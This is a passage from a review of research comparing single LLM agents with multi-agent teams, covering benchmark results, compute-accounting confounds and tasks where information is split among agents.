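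Later results show that the penalty depends on how the pair works together. In May 2026, the benchmark's site, CooperBench (2026), reported results for a team with a lead agent, a shared task list and a shared notepad. *Relic* (2026) tested another way of organising a pair, using Claude Opus 4.6 on a subset of 47 tasks.

| Source | Solo agent | Ordinary pair | Structured pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatua and colleagues | about 50% | about 25% | – |
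| CooperBench | 56% | 51% | 61% |
| *Relic* | 55% | 28% | 60% |

Structure removed the penalty in both later comparisons, but the evidence that a structured pair beats one agent is weaker. *Relic*'s lead over the solo agent is two tasks out of 47, which could easily be chance. In the May results, the structured team's median time per task was about 14% longer than the solo agent's, so the team may have used more computation.

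### Cooperation or extra computation?

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system joins their answers together. Agents in the other three kinds exchange messages through a coordinator, directly with each other, or both ways. The table shows the relative difference between each team's score and the single agent's on five of the benchmarks.

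| Task | Single agent's score | Team without messages | Best team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | +6% |
| Software repair | 52% | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −39% |

The average change across all six benchmarks and all four kinds of team was −0.3%. The teams did worst on planning, where each step depends on the one before. To craft an item, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished in three steps. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, a second to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the item.

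Financial analysis suits a team better, because separate agents can look into company filings, news and operations. But agents that never communicated achieved about 70% of the largest gain, so most of the improvement came from doing more work in parallel, and at most about 30% came from exchanging messages.

Kim and colleagues state that they gave all systems the same number of reasoning tokens, the units of text a model generates while thinking, with a mean of 4,800 per trial. However, their efficiency figures suggest that total token use differed. The single agent earned 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens and the team with a coordinator earned 21.5, but their average success rates were almost the same, so the team must have used about three times as many tokens per task.

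Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, argue that many reported gains from teams come from computation that researchers didn't account for. Their theoretical argument is the earlier one about central controllers, applied to messages. An agent that holds all the information relevant to a question, $C$, could write a team's messages, $M$, itself, so its lowest achievable error rate, $P_e$, can't be higher:

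$$P_e(C) \le P_e(M).$$

They tested this on questions that require combining several facts, giving a single agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens. The table shows accuracy averaged over four models and two sets of questions.

| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Team working in sequence | Team that debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
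| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams led only at the smallest cap, which Tran and Kiela say is too small for useful reasoning. The comparison at 1,000 tokens even favoured the teams somewhat, because models don't have to use their full allowance and the single agent used less of it. On the harder set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 260 thinking tokens on average when working alone and about 530 as a team working in sequence.

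Tran and Kiela themselves offer one reply to this criticism. Their inequality assumes the best possible use of the information, but real models lose track of long or confusing text. When they replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, the team working in sequence clearly beat the single agent. Their experiments also gave the agents no tools, and Kim and colleagues argue that tasks without an environment to explore are a poor guide to when teams help. The financial results from Kim and colleagues are the strongest evidence against the criticism. As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues propose that a team helps when a single agent would succeed less than about 45% of the time.

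Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested that rule on customer service, with a model playing the customer. A coordinator talked to the customer, a second agent used the database and a third gave advice on company policy. All three shared one token limit, based on how many tokens a single agent had used. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and service domain that passed the study's basic validity checks, and tied in the other. In two of those combinations the rule predicted a gain, but the team did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points. Without a token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

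This result is strong evidence against one team, rather than against teams in general. Yang and Shi acknowledge that their coordinator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and that the database agent did not exactly follow about three quarters of its orders to change data. The simulated customer also affected the result. In the combination that tied, switching to the benchmark's usual customer model gave the team a 10-point lead.

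Whether a team and a single agent have equal budgets depends on what researchers count. Yang and Shi found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on total tokens would mostly penalize a team for reading the same material several times. They limited only the tokens that the agents wrote.

### Splitting the information

Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes that one agent could hold all the information. A benchmark can rule this out, as *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) does in 65 decision tasks. In one task, four agents must choose where people should go in an emergency. All four know facts that make West City and East Town look attractive. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release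 water. An agent needs both facts to see that the bridge will flood. The other two agents hold facts that together rule out East Town, which leaves North Hill. None of the agents knows that the others have different information.

Across 15 models, teams whose members each had a share of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Li and colleagues generated most of the tasks automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with one agent's share. A lack of computation can't explain the gap, since the team members discussed the task over several rounds and the single agent didn't. These tasks are therefore a much better test of cooperation than tasks that one agent could finish alone.

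The researchers also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. The table shows how often individuals chose correctly.

| | Own facts, before discussion | Own facts, after discussion | All facts from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed about 54% of the gap between partial and full information for people and 31% for GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once somebody mentioned it but seldom asked what others might know. A simple set of rules for the discussion improved results substantially. In the 1,620 experiments of *Silo-Bench* (2026), by contrast, agents exchanged information readily but failed to combine it. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), two agents had to agree on a route through a maze when each couldn't see about half the cells. Models that did well alone did worse when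 paired with a copy of themselves.

Language models don't always fail when teammates hold different information, as players do in Hanabi. Chirra and colleagues had coding agents write programs to play the two-player game. Paired with copies of themselves, these programs scored up to 21.93 out of 25, compared with 17.5 for the best earlier method based on language models.

Permissions can also make every agent necessary. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), four agents work on one code change. Only the implementer can edit the code, only the agent in charge of testing can submit it, and the reviewer and the code owner hold private notes and approval rights. But each agent's instructions specify which notes to consult and which steps it controls, so the benchmark tests whether agents follow a known procedure more than whether they can work out what a teammate needs.

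*MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) splits information among agents in three kinds of task. Its main results compare ways of organising the team but include no single agent that has all the information, which makes the scores harder to interpret. In the scheduling task, five agents with private calendars must find a 20-minute slot when all of them are free. Every instance has at least two such slots, yet the best teams found one only 63.5% of the time. Agents might miss a slot because they share too little information or because they misread a calendar. In 15 of 40 failures that the researchers examined, the main problem was that an agent misjudged whether a proposed time worked, a mistake that a single agent with all five calendars might also make.

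Chu and colleagues measure communication overhead by counting the tokens in the messages, which can miss extra computation. In their grid game, message tokens fell from 5,897 to 3,916 when GPT-5-nano agents decided whether and to whom to send a message instead of messaging a random teammate. But the tokens the agents generated while making those decisions and writing the messages rose from 8,674 to 10,016.

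The grid game resembles Level-Based Foraging. Four to eight agents see only their surroundings, collect resources and carry them to warehouses. Chu and colleagues also ran this task without messages, and agents that simply remembered what they had seen scored 83% to 86% as high as the best communicating team with the same model. Agents can therefore do much of the work separately, as they can on the foraging maps without the "c" flag.
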